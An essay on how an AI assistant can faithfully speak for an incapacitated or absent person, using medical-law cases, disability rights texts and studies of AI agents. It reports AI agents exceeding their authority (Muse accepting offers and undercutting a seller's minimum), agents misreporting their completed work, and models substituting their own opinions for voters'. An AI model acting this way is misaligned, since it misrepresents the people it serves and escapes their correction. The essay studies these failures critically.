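# Speaking for someone who cannot check what is said: how an AI can represent an absent person faithfully

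## What it means to speak for someone who cannot check

People have long spoken on behalf of others. Lawyers state their clients' positions in court, relatives tell doctors what an unconscious patient would want, ghostwriters draft other people's memoirs in the first person, and AI systems now answer email and bargain over prices in their users' names. Usually the person can read or hear the result and correct it. Speaking for someone is harder when they are out of reach, unconscious, mentally incapacitated or dead, and the statement takes effect before they can object, if they ever can.

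The *principal* is the person being spoken for, the *representative* is whoever speaks for them, and the *audience* is the people or systems who receive the statement. "Principal" comes from agency law, the law of acting for others, where the representative would be called an "agent". That word is a poor fit for AI because engineers use it for any program that acts by itself over many steps, and because the legal sense assumes somebody is in charge. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the standard definition, under which an agent agrees to act on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control", which a sedated principal cannot exercise. The law partly allows for this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) mentions agency of necessity, a narrow category that arises without the principal's consent.

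*The record* is everything the principal personally said, wrote, signed or chose that bears on the question. It excludes any reply that an assistant wrote and sent from the principal's account without the principal seeing it, even if that reply is in the same folder as the principal's own letters.

To *endorse* a statement is to accept it as one's own after learning what the representative said, to whom and why. A person may stand by a remark made to a friend but be appalled to find it in a newspaper. *Drift* is the gap between what the representative says and what the principal would endorse, including how that gap grows over time. If the principal is unconscious, nobody can observe this gap directly, because only the representative's statement is available to inspect.

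Drift can also start before the first statement. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on delegation to AI, points out that the agent may misunderstand what the principal meant, and that the misunderstanding will affect its later behaviour. The principal cannot see the misunderstanding directly, since it lies in the agent's internal state. Someone can detect it only by watching what the agent does.

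### How common the situation is

In medicine, a person who cannot check what is said for them may be a patient who lacks *decision-making capacity*. In England and Wales, having capacity means being able to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and to communicate a decision. The Mental Capacity Act, as quoted in *Conceptualising Lived Experience in Mental Health Research*, applies where an impaired or disturbed mind or brain leaves someone unable to decide "in relation to the matter". Capacity depends on the particular decision, so a patient may be able to choose who visits but not to weigh up an operation.

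About a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack capacity when key medical decisions must be made, according to Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Most of these cases are probably clear-cut. In *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment*, a study of acute medical wards, 52 of 195 patients could not consent, and 38 of those 52 were unconscious, unable to communicate or too impaired to give their name or date of birth. The share rises with the severity of the setting, to around 70% in care homes and 90% in critical care, according to *Unpacking the ‘black box of horrendousness’*.

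Psychiatric figures are less settled. Funer and Hempeler cite averages of 40–45% of inpatients, while *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* includes a review of 37 studies in which a median of 29% lacked capacity for treatment decisions, with the middle half of estimates ranging from 22% to 44%. The studies differed considerably in design and in how they measured capacity, so neither number deserves much weight alone.

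Nobody designed personal AI agents for these patients, but some patients like these now have one. Meta's Muse sends emails and books travel for its users. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set it up in its first six weeks, and that a quarter of them used it daily. OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, also send emails and make purchases. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI opened them in December 2026 to subscribers paying $20 a month and to users in Europe. OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing dots*, describes them as "an extension of you". Among ten million people, some will be in intensive care on any given day, and their agents will still have access to their mailboxes.

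### Ana's four requests

Ana, an invented example, is 61, chairs a housing co-operative, and is sedated in intensive care for three weeks. Her AI assistant has six years of her email and a short *advance directive*, a document she signed while well that gives instructions for decisions others may later have to make on her behalf. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who call such directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". Ana made a decision when she signed hers, whereas a remark in an email is only evidence of what she might decide.

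The assistant receives four requests. A doctor asks whether Ana would accept dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood because the kidneys have failed. The co-operative wants her position on a proposed sale. Her brother asks what she thinks of his plan, and a reporter wants a quotation. When the requests arrive, nobody knows how long Ana will be sedated or what state she will be in afterwards.

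### What checking does

When a ghostwriter's client strikes out a sentence she would never have said, she protects the book's readers from being misled about her. Her correction also helps the ghostwriter with the next chapter, and once she approves the text, she is responsible for what it says. A lawyer's client who objects to a line of argument does much the same, as does an AI user who rewrites a suggested reply before sending it.

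Some mistakes are found only when somebody checks. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' reports of delegated work gone wrong. In 679 of them, or 10.3%, the agent had misreported its own actions. One user found that one of 15 files had never changed, although the agent had said the update was complete. Because these figures come from user reports, they don't measure how often agents misreport, and they omit every misreport that no one found.

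Checking can fail even when the principal is at home with a phone. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing about it. He had granted "always allow" permissions, according to KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, but had assumed that Muse would ask him before accepting an offer. When selling another item, Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Robb was at least able to complain, make peace with the buyer and disconnect Muse from most of his apps, all within weeks.

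Other failures take longer to discover. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, cites a public list of 59 incidents involving AI agents, compiled by the security firm Manifold. The median incident took 70 days to discover, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59. The list covers far more than misstatements, and Vogel runs an organisation that campaigns for AI governance. Even so, the median delay is more than three times Ana's three weeks.

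The makers of these products rely on the user to check. In OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), the user gives a dot its goals and defines what it may do on its own, and the company promises to "keep important decisions in your hands". This is a sensible design for a user who can respond. But when Ana's assistant asks for approval, the question goes to a phone in a hospital locker. If the assistant waits, a doctor who needs an answer tonight won't get one. If it acts on whatever standing permission Ana once gave, it risks overreach, meaning speech or action outside what she authorised.

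Ana's deputy at the co-operative could help check the answers by catching a wrong date or a claim that contradicts one of Ana's letters. But the deputy, like the AI, can only guess what Ana would endorse, and may want the sale to go through. Ana's brother is even less suited to checking, because he is the audience for one of the answers.

### Why feedback stops working

Developers train language models partly on human judgments. Usually, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers higher. After release, users give more feedback when they edit a draft, reject an action or complain.

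None of this measures whether Ana would endorse a statement. The people who compared answers during training had never heard of her. They could judge whether a reply about the sale was clear, polite and plausible for a co-operative chair, but such a reply can still be the opposite of what she thinks. Her own past corrections are better evidence because they show where the assistant used to get her wrong, but they concern old questions. Once she is sedated, only the audience is left to react. A board is pleased to get a firm answer, and a brother is pleased to hear that his plan is excellent. If the developers or the assistant treat those reactions as feedback, they reward agreement with whoever is asking. This is most dangerous with a *counterparty*, an audience whose interests differ from the principal's, such as the buyer in a sale.

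Silence changes its meaning too, and a little arithmetic shows by how much. Let *e* be the chance that the principal would not endorse a given statement, and *c* the chance that she objects when she would not. Suppose she never objects to a statement that she does endorse. If she has raised no objection, the chance that the statement is wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ec*).

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an error (*e*) is 10% and the chance that a principal who reads her mail would catch and report it (*c*) is 80%. If she stays silent, the chance of error falls to about 2%. Ana can't check what is said for her, so *c* is zero, and after three weeks without a complaint the chance of error is still 10%. An assistant that learned over six years to read silence as consent will therefore be wrong about five times as often as it expects when it speaks for Ana. Because she sends no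 corrections, it also can't learn from one mistake how to avoid the next.

### Kinds of absence

How much this matters depends on what the principal can still supply later.

| Kind of absence | Example | The principal's views meanwhile | What is still recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable but unchanged | A traveller without a signal, a prisoner without visits | Continue to develop, unseen | A full review on return |
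| Incapacitated, may recover | Sedation, delirium, some strokes | Suspended or confused | A review, if capacity returns |
| Incapacitated for good | Advanced dementia | Present likes and dislikes, perhaps at odds with earlier views | The record and present reactions, but no considered review |
| Dead | | None | The record, and what others remember |

Accountability is easy with the traveller, because she will come back and say what her representative got wrong. But she keeps reading and thinking while she is away, and her views may change. A prisoner who hears the news may also change his mind while his representative faithfully repeats last year's opinion. Ana forms no new opinions while sedated, so there are none for the assistant to miss. But someone who wakes after three weeks in intensive care may judge the whole episode differently than they would have when they went in.

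Waiting is most useful in the first two kinds of absence, because the principal may still be able to answer later. With permanent incapacity or death, waiting only gives the representative more time to search the record. The representative often cannot tell which kind of absence it faces. Ana's absence counts as recoverable only because of a prognosis, which may change while the board waits for a reply.

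Clinicians cannot always tell whether the patient in front of them is able to check what is said on her behalf. *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity* cites findings that 26% of medical inpatients lacked the capacity to make medical decisions and that clinicians recognised this in only 42% of them. A patient who nods when someone reads a statement aloud may therefore seem to have checked it when she has not. The opposite error is to treat incapacity as all-or-nothing and stop asking a patient who could still have answered a simpler question.

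### Kinds of statement

Statements also differ in how much of them comes from the representative. Suppose a traveller once wrote to a colleague, "I don't take meetings before ten." From that one sentence her representative might produce any of these:

1. *Verbatim relay.* The representative forwards the sentence, with its date.
2. *Paraphrase.* "She prefers to meet later in the morning." A rule has already softened into a preference.
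3. *Answer inferred from the record.* Someone proposes a breakfast at half past eight, and the representative replies that she would decline.
4. *New position.* Someone asks whether the whole office should open later, and the representative replies that she is in favour. She never addressed the question.
5. *Binding commitment.* The representative signs a contract for the new opening hours in her name.

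Even the first of these involves a choice, since somebody picked that sentence out of thousands as relevant to the question. By the fourth, almost all the content is the representative's. The fifth can also bind the principal legally. *Law at the Speed of AI* quotes a definition of agency as the authority "to create legal relations" between a principal and third parties. The principal may be bound by a deal she never approved if her own words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the representative had authority. Muse covered most of this range in one sale. It passed on an address that Robb had written into a template and closed a bargain he had not seen.

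Reaching a deal is poor evidence that an agent has represented someone faithfully. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents that negotiate for people. It counts a negotiation as a *faithful success* only if the agent reaches an agreement within its instructions when one is possible, reaches no agreement when that is impossible, and commits no breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The paper also reports how often agents reach a deal, but does not treat that rate as a measure of any of the agent's duties.

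The steps are ordered by how much the representative adds, but adding more does not always do more harm. An accurate quotation handed to a reporter may harm Ana more than an invented opinion given to her brother over the phone. Her four requests also do not each match a single step. The doctor's question calls for a relay if the directive covers dialysis and for an inference if it does not. The co-operative might accept an old email or might want a vote. Her brother's plan may be newer than anything in the mailbox, in which case any opinion of it would be a new position. The reporter wants a quotation, which has the form of a verbatim relay, but Ana may never have said anything on the subject.

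## What counts as a faithful statement

Suppose Ana's directive doesn't mention dialysis, but her assistant finds an email she sent her sister four years ago, just after visiting a friend with permanent kidney failure. She wrote, "I couldn't live like that." Ana's own kidneys will probably recover within weeks, but her doctor wants to know tonight whether she would accept dialysis. The assistant could forward the email, infer from it that she would refuse, infer that she would accept because her case is so different from her friend's, or reply that dialysis is plainly good for her.

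Courts and philosophers have argued since the 1970s over which of these replies is faithful to a patient. They mostly have in mind a *surrogate*, a human who makes medical decisions for a patient unable to make them. A surrogate chooses a treatment, whereas an AI representative usually only makes a statement. If dialysis is best for Ana but she would have hated it, a surrogate who chooses it may still have chosen well, but a representative who tells the doctor "Ana wants dialysis" has told him something false.

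### Only what she said

The most cautious standard is to follow only the principal's *expressed wishes*. New York's highest court did so in *O'Connor* (1988), the case of a 77-year-old woman whom several strokes had left unable to decide for herself. The court ordered a feeding tube over her family's objection. As the US Supreme Court later summarised the ruling, the New York judges thought that nobody should substitute their own view of an acceptable quality of life for another person's, so they confined the inquiry to "the patient's expressed intent". This leaves little room for a surrogate's own opinions. The standard appeals for an AI representative for the same reason, since anything a language model adds to Ana's record does not come from Ana.

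Courts have to decide how strong the evidence of a patient's wishes must be. Nancy Cruzan was in a persistent vegetative state after an accident, and her parents wanted to stop the tube feeding that kept her alive. About a year before the accident, she had told a housemate that she would not want to live as a "vegetable". A Missouri trial judge thought this suggested that she would want the feeding to stop. The state's supreme court required *clear and convincing* evidence, a stricter standard than the "more likely than not" of an ordinary lawsuit, and ruled that her remark, which never mentioned feeding or treatment, fell short. In *Cruzan* (1990) the US Supreme Court let Missouri's rule stand, mainly because new evidence of the patient's wishes or a medical advance may still put things right if doctors wrongly continue treatment, but nobody can correct a wrongful withdrawal.

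The judges gave no numbers, but their reasoning has a simple form. Let *q* be the chance that the patient would have refused, and suppose that wrongly stopping is *k* times as bad as wrongly continuing. Stopping then has the lower expected cost only if

*q* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

The surrogate must be more than 50% sure if the two mistakes are equally bad, and more than 90% sure if wrongly stopping is nine times as bad. In his dissent, Justice Brennan in effect disputed the value of *k* by arguing that, from the patient's point of view, a mistake in either direction is irrevocable. New witnesses came forward later in 1990, a Missouri judge found the proof sufficient, and Cruzan died that December, nearly eight years after her accident.

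In *Matter of Conroy* (1985), New Jersey's supreme court accepted almost anything that bears on a patient's intent as evidence, including a living will, instructions to a friend, religious belief, a pattern of choices about her own care, and reactions to other people's treatment. It also admitted that it had been wrong, nine years earlier, to disregard what Karen Quinlan told her friends. But the weight of a remark depends on how long ago the person made it, how consistent, thoughtful and specific it was, and how mature she was at the time. An offhand comment by someone young and healthy is weak evidence twenty years later, but a considered position may carry a lot of weight, especially if she wrote it down and kept to it for years or acted on it.

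By these criteria, Ana's email is middling evidence. She was 57 and made the statement in writing, but only once, in distress, and about another person's illness. The expressed-wishes standard is also more limiting the more novel the question is. If Ana never addressed a matter, a representative bound by the standard can say nothing about it, even if anyone who knew her would be sure of her view.

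### What she would have said

Under *substituted judgment*, a surrogate decides as the patient would have decided. The doctrine is older than the medical cases. In 1816 an English court used it to authorise a gift from the estate of a man who could no longer manage his affairs, reasoning from the motives that would have moved him. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, separate two elements of the doctrine, either of which can fail without the other. The first is a factual question about what the patient would have chosen in the present circumstances if she had been able to choose. The second is a moral claim that this choice should be followed.

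*Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* is the leading American case and one of the hardest. Joseph Saikewicz was 67 and had leukaemia. He had lived in state institutions since 1923, could not speak, and had a mental age of under three. Chemotherapy offered a 30–40% chance of a remission lasting perhaps two to thirteen months. Without it he would die within weeks or months, probably without much pain. Most patients in that position choose chemotherapy. Liacos (1977) explained why the Massachusetts court nevertheless approved withholding the treatment.

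Liacos reasoned that most patients know why they are suffering, and that hope makes it bearable. Saikewicz would have felt only pain and fear, in strange surroundings and possibly under restraint. The right comparison would be with people who knew only that something unfamiliar would hurt them, for benefits they could not understand. So what most patients chose had no direct bearing on what he would choose. The court's test was what he would decide if he were competent, "but taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual". Saikewicz died of pneumonia in September 1976, without pain, before the court published its opinion.

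Liacos wrote that statistics on what most people would choose are important evidence, provided that those people's circumstances really resemble the patient's. This condition matters for a language model because it has processed far more of what people in general say about illness and housing than of what Ana says. If it answers for her based on what people generally say, the doctor or the board gets the majority's opinion presented as hers.

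*Matter of Conroy* deals with the more common patient, who was once competent but left little evidence of their wishes. Claire Conroy was an 84-year-old nursing-home resident with a feeding tube. For patients like her, with severe and permanent impairments and about a year or less to live, the court allowed a surrogate to refuse life-sustaining treatment if any one of three tests was met.

| Test | Evidence of the patient's wishes | Evidence about her condition |
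|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Clear proof that she would have refused | Enough medical information for an informed choice |
| Limited-objective | Some trustworthy evidence that she would have refused | Unavoidable pain, with burdens that markedly outweigh any enjoyment |
| Pure-objective | None needed | The same, with pain so severe that treatment would be inhumane |

If a patient meets none of these tests, treatment continues. It also continues, even under the last test, if she had wished to stay alive whatever the pain. The less evidence there is of her wishes, the more evidence of her suffering the court requires. Without adequate proof of what she wanted, the court also stops describing the decision as hers, calling it "naive to pretend" that the surrogate is exercising her right to self-determination. A representative can be equally candid on any subject. If it has little record of what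 Ana wanted, it may still have something useful to tell the doctor, but it should not present that as Ana's view.

### Whether there is an answer to find

All this assumes that there is something Ana would have said. For Saikewicz that is doubtful. He had never been competent, so a competent Saikewicz would have been a different person, and nobody can say what that person would have wanted. The court then asked this imaginary man to allow for the real one's inability to understand. Its reasoning depended on the real man's likely pain and fear, which are facts about his interests. Liacos conceded that such a case may need more objective criteria, but he would not give up trying to match the patient's own desires.

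The objection also applies to ordinary people. As Wilkinson and colleagues note, critics of preference prediction argue that people often cannot predict their decisions until they are in the situation, and that their preferences may form in response to it. A conversation with a particular doctor can help form the preference that the doctor then records. If so, a patient who never had that conversation may have had no preference to discover.

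The question about dialysis could have reached Ana in many ordinary ways: from a doctor or from her brother, on a good day or a bad one, with the risks first or the benefits first. Let *p* be the share of these occasions on which she would have said yes. If *p* is 0.6, someone who knows everything about her and always answers "yes" matches her on 60% of them. The highest possible match rate is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Reading another thousand emails would not raise it, because nobody asked her, so no fact makes one of these occasions the real one. The accurate statement on such a question is that she could have said yes or no.

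Substituted judgment can still be useful despite this. Ana may have no definite view on selling the co-operative's building at a particular price, but she may have opposed any sale that put every tenant on the street, however the question was put to her. For questions like the second, *p* is close to 0 or 1. Before answering, a representative can therefore vary the question, its wording and the imagined occasion, and check whether the record still supports the same reply. If the reply changes, the representative has a good reason not to answer in her name. A stable reply doesn't prove that the model is right about her, since a model can be consistently wrong.

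### Whether her answer should decide

If the factual question has an answer, one argument for obeying it is equality. Liacos held that a person who cannot decide keeps the same rights as one who can, since "the value of human dignity extends to both". *Matter of Conroy* adds an analogy with wills, in which the law carries out a dead woman's bequests although she will never see anyone receive them. The analogy works well for an advance directive, which the patient wrote, but less well for a choice she never made. The US Supreme Court noted in *Cruzan* that an incompetent person cannot make an informed and voluntary choice to exercise a right, so somebody else must exercise it for her. A hypothetical refusal is evidence about Ana, but she has not refused anything.

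The right answer is not always enough, either. Wilkinson and colleagues report a criticism of tools that would predict a patient's choice from the choices of demographically similar people. On this view, respecting Ana means deciding for reasons she would rely on, and a correct guess from her age and sex does not do that. The criticism has more force for speech than for treatment. Dialysis has the same effect on her kidneys whatever led the doctor to start it, but a co-operative board will ask why its chair opposes a sale, and a representative who invents a reason misrepresents her even if the conclusion is right.

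### The earlier self and the present one

Illness can also change what a person wants. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with advanced dementia whom a visiting medical student called "one of the happiest people I have known". *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) retells the case. Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo had signed a directive years earlier refusing everything but palliative care if she developed dementia, and that she now has a treatable illness. Her doctors must decide whether to follow the directive and let her die.

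Dworkin says yes. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as pleasure and comfort, from *critical interests*, which rest on a person's convictions about what makes her life good as a whole. Margo can still enjoy things but can no longer form such convictions, so the ones she formed earlier still stand. Her earlier autonomy, which he calls precedent autonomy, also covers the end of her life. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he had considered a less comfortable case, a patient who now wants care that would make him a serious burden on his family. If people's lives go better when they are not such burdens, is getting that care really in the patient's interest?

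The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that healthy people sign such directives knowing little about what dementia will be like for them, and that many do not think of their lives as a single story that needs a fitting end. Dresser added that the woman with dementia still has pleasures to lose, and that the state has good reason to protect her. In a passage reproduced by the Diversity Reading List, a catalogue of philosophical texts, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska instead disputes Dworkin's premises that patients with dementia can no longer generate critical interests and that they have lost the capacity for autonomy.

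Jaworska's reply to Dworkin depends on whether the patient still values anything, as distinct from wanting it for the moment. That varies with the patient and the stage of the disease, so her reply is strongest in mild and moderate dementia, while most of Dworkin's argument still holds at the very end. Dresser's point about ignorance applies at every stage, and also to Ana's email, since she had seen a dialysis ward only once, as a visitor.

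A surrogate has to choose between the earlier Margo and the present one, because doctors will either treat her or not. A representative often doesn't have to choose, since it can report both that she signed a refusal in 2019 and that this week she is cheerful and accepts her medicine. It should not blend these into a claim such as "Margo has mixed feelings about treatment", which was never true of her. Ana is sedated and has no present wishes to set against her old ones. If she wakes delirious and pulls at the dialysis line, the doctor needs to know that too, but a few hours of confusion are very different from the settled contentment that makes Margo's case hard.

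### What is good for her

English law relies less on guessing. Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires anyone deciding for a person who lacks capacity to work out that person's *best interests*. The decision-maker must consider whether and when she is likely to regain capacity, and must involve her as far as possible. He must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially any relevant written statement, and the beliefs and values that would have influenced her. Where practicable, he must consult anyone she named, her carers, and anyone holding her power of attorney. If the decision concerns life-sustaining treatment, he must not be motivated by a desire to bring about her death.

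That list includes nearly everything a substituted judgment would need, but it leads to a different kind of conclusion. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explain that this is "not a test of 'substituted judgement'" but an objective one, in which no factor has automatic priority. Well-considered written statements are likely to carry particular weight, but other considerations can outweigh them. One exception is an advance refusal of treatment, which is not weighed against other factors. Under section 11 of the Act, even an attorney whom the patient appointed must act subject to her advance refusals, and he cannot refuse life-sustaining treatment for her unless the document appointing him expressly allows it.

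The great merit of the best interests standard is that it can always be applied. Even a patient with no relatives, letters or known opinions has interests that a doctor can serve tonight. The standard also guards against relatives who present their own preferences as the patient's, and it sensibly allows for waiting. According to the notes, the question about regaining capacity is there in case the decision can be put off until she can make it herself. But the standard is nearly useless for deciding what a representative may say on someone's behalf. A sale could benefit Ana without her being in favour of it. If the assistant thinks the sale is good for her, it should either tell the board that this is its own opinion or leave it out.

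### Interpreting her will and preferences

Article 12 of the UN disability convention takes another approach, requiring safeguards that respect "the rights, will and preferences of the person" (in the text reproduced by the International Disability Alliance) and are free of conflicts of interest and undue influence. *General comment No. 1* (2014), by the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, says that when others cannot determine an adult's will and preferences even after significant efforts, they must use the "best interpretation" of them and abandon best interests altogether. It also says that the person keeps the right to take risks and make mistakes, and that she, not a doctor assessing her capacity, should decide when her advance directive comes into force.

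The committee wants states to abolish substitute decision-making. A one-word correction by the United Nations (2018) greatly broadened what that term covers. The original definition required three features: somebody removes the person's legal capacity, someone other than the person can appoint the decision-maker, and the decision rests on objective best interests. The correction changed "and" to "or", so any one of these is enough. The committee's comments do not bind governments, but a compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) shows it still criticising Kiribati for relying on families and others to decide.

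Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, reads "best" as a requirement on the process of interpretation, which must respect both the truth and the person's other rights under the convention. Accuracy is not enough, because interpreting people changes them. Offering someone a new option can be good support and undermining her confidence is abuse, but either may give her a preference she did not have before, and an interpreter could report that preference with perfect accuracy.

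Half of this argument does not apply to a principal who is sedated or dead, since nobody can alter her preferences by asking about them. But what the representative says may still change how other people remember her views. If the assistant tells the board that Ana opposes the sale, her colleagues may start to remember her as having always opposed it.

Skowron also points out that "Do whatever you like" may express a boss's trust, a patient's sense of coercion or a lover's annoyance, and a listener can tell which only by knowing the speaker. Likewise, "I couldn't live like that" in Ana's email expresses sympathy if she exaggerates whenever she is upset, but is closer to a refusal if she chooses her words carefully. Other scholars whom Skowron discusses think that people can reach some understanding of a person's values and beliefs even when her view on a particular question is unknowable.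 A representative who cannot know Ana's view can therefore still tell the board what she cared about and leave the members to draw their own conclusions.

### What she would want if she knew more

Ana may have written her email believing that everyone who starts dialysis stays on it for life. *Ideal-adviser* theories in ethics address this sort of mistake by defining what is good for a person as, roughly, what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of her would want for her actual self. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, but only to the extent that their extrapolated wishes agree. His proposal was about humanity as a whole, but it can easily be applied to one absent person.

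Representing what Ana would want if she were better informed is appealing because people often act on false beliefs. Someone who follows her instructions to the letter when she was plainly misinformed is not serving her. Endorsement already makes a small correction for false beliefs, because it depends on what she would accept once informed.

But the more we idealise Ana, the less the result resembles her. Philosophers have objected that a perfectly informed adviser might be so unlike the original person that her advice has no special authority, and that different routes to full information might produce different advisers. The second objection is a worse form of the indeterminacy problem, because nobody has met any of these advisers. Idealisation also lets the model explain away any disagreement with the record by supposing that Ana would agree with it if she had its information, and she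 cannot object. A representative can safely correct a fact she relied on, such as whether the treatment is temporary, and say that it has done so, but it has no comparable check on supposed improvements to her values.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists distinguish two kinds of representative: a *delegate*, who votes as the constituents would, and a *trustee*, who votes as he judges best for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee view to the electors of Bristol in 1774: "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), accepted part of each view. She argued that a representative must act independently, in the interests of the people represented, but should not normally end up at odds with their wishes, and owes them an explanation if he does. An absent principal can't receive that explanation unless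 she returns.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had language models play both roles. They used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. As a delegate, a model predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well the person would fare after a "yes" and after a "no", in each of six consecutive five-year periods. The researchers then added up the scores for each option as

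*U*(α) = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + … + α⁵*u*₅

and counted a vote for whichever total was higher. With α near 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. A simpler version weighed one short-term score against one long-term score. The team also asked each model for its own opinion of every policy, with no voter in view.

On policies that experts disagree about, the models voted closer to their own default views as long-term trustees than as delegates. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default view for 57% of voters when it acted as a delegate and 72% when it acted as a trustee. For GPT-4o, the match rose from 63% to 83%. Most of the shift was in votes cast on behalf of people whose views differed from the models' defaults. Across the models, votes on behalf of Republican profiles matched the default 19% of the time with the model as delegate and nearly 62% with the model as trustee,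 while the match for Democratic profiles fell from 92% to 86%. Votes on behalf of poorer voters shifted much more than those on behalf of richer ones.

On five topics with an expert consensus, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, trustees' votes were generally closer than delegates' to what experts recommend. This supports trustees less than it seems to, because every model's default opinion already agreed with the experts on those topics, and a model that replaced the voter's view with its own would have produced the same result. A representative told to do what is best for Ana is likely to decide that its existing opinion is best for her. The voters were also synthetic, so Fulay and colleagues could not check whether a real person would have cast the delegate's vote or been grateful for the trustee's. The models are now well behind the best available, but the two larger ones showed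 wider gaps between the roles than their smaller counterparts, which gives no reason to expect that greater capability alone will fix the problem.

### When patients want leeway

Many patients, when asked, want something other than a representative who matches their own answer as often as possible. Sehgal and colleagues (1992), in *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, asked 150 people on dialysis whether they would want it to continue if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They also asked how much leeway the patient's doctor and surrogate should have to override that answer in the patient's best interests. Of these patients, 39% would allow no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway. Puchalski and colleagues (2000) asked two groups of seriously ill or elderly hospital patients who should decide about resuscitation if they lost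 capacity. They found that 71% of one group and 78% of the other preferred their family and doctor to decide, even over the patients' own stated preferences.

For these patients, a surrogate's accuracy, which later evidence shows to be modest, is only partly relevant. If a patient gives her daughter complete leeway, the daughter can choose something the patient would not have chosen without letting her down. Overruling the daughter with a more accurate prediction would let the patient down, because she wanted her daughter to decide. The 39% who allow no leeway want their own preferences followed. Nobody can tell from a patient's medical preferences which group she belongs to, so somebody has to ask her beforehand.

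The patients in both studies gave leeway to relatives and doctors, people they knew or expected to be at the bedside, so their answers probably shouldn't be read as permission for an AI. They also gave it for decisions, and a woman who trusts her husband to choose her treatment has not agreed to let him misrepresent her opinions.

### An order of precedence

These standards conflict mainly when a representative treats them as rival answers to one question. They fit together better in order of how much of the content comes from the principal herself:

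1. *A decision she made that covers the case.* This may be a valid refusal or a signed instruction, or a choice of who should decide. The representative passes it on and adds nothing.
2. *Her own words on the question, short of a decision.* The representative quotes them with their date and occasion, and points out any way in which the present situation differs.
3. *An answer inferred from the record.* This is substituted judgment. The inference must survive changes in how the question is put, and the required confidence rises with the harm a mistake would do. The representative presents it as an inference.
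4. *Her values, without a verdict.* Here the best interpretation of her will and preferences is a description of what mattered to her.
5. *Abstention.* The representative declines to state a position for her and says that none is known.

The list does not include the best-interests standard because that standard governs what other people should do for her in their own names. It also has no separate entry for her better-informed self, which matters only when the representative corrects a simple factual error behind something she said.

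In principle, accuracy should set the order, and a good inference from six years of email may well be closer to Ana's view than one stale remark. The second step handles part of this problem, since the representative moves on when a remark does not fit the situation. But nobody can measure the accuracy of a particular inference while Ana is sedated, and ranking answers by the model's own confidence would be only as reliable as that confidence. Her remarks come first because anyone can check whether she wrote a sentence.

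The assistant can stop at the second step when answering the doctor's question. Ana made no decision about dialysis, and her email concerns a permanent condition that she does not have. The assistant should send the doctor the sentence from her email with its date, explain that she was writing about a friend with permanent kidney failure, and add that it has found nothing about temporary treatment. It might also infer that she would accept a few weeks of dialysis, but the doctor does not need that inference. With no clear refusal and a good chance of recovery, he would probably start treatment under any of these standards, and he can stop it later if better evidence turns up. If her directive had refused dialysis in these circumstances, the first step would have settled the question against treatment.

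Suppose that last year Ana wrote a letter opposing the co-operative's sale to a developer because the tenants would lose their homes. The buyer now is a housing charity that promises to let the tenants stay. Her letter doesn't show that she would oppose this sale, but the assistant would be guessing if it said she would support it, since she may have had other objections that she never needed to write down. The assistant can give the board her letter and point out that her stated concern was the tenants' security, but it should add that she has taken no position on this buyer. If the sale can wait three weeks, the board may be able to ask her.

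Her brother's plan is newer than anything in the mailbox, so the assistant should say it does not know what she thinks of it. It may well have a record of her general opinion of his plans. If she once told a friend that he never finishes anything, the quotation would be accurate and relevant, but she would probably be horrified to learn that the assistant had repeated it to him. The order of precedence determines what a representative may claim about her views, but does not give it permission to share them.

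The reporter wants to quote Ana, and even a good inference about her views can't supply her words. If Ana has made a public statement on the subject, the assistant can point to it and give the date. Otherwise it should reply that she is unavailable and has made no statement.

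## Recording the person's views while they can still give them

Ana's assistant found nothing about temporary dialysis in her directive or in six years of email. Nobody had asked her about it while she was well, when she could have answered in a few minutes.

### What to ask

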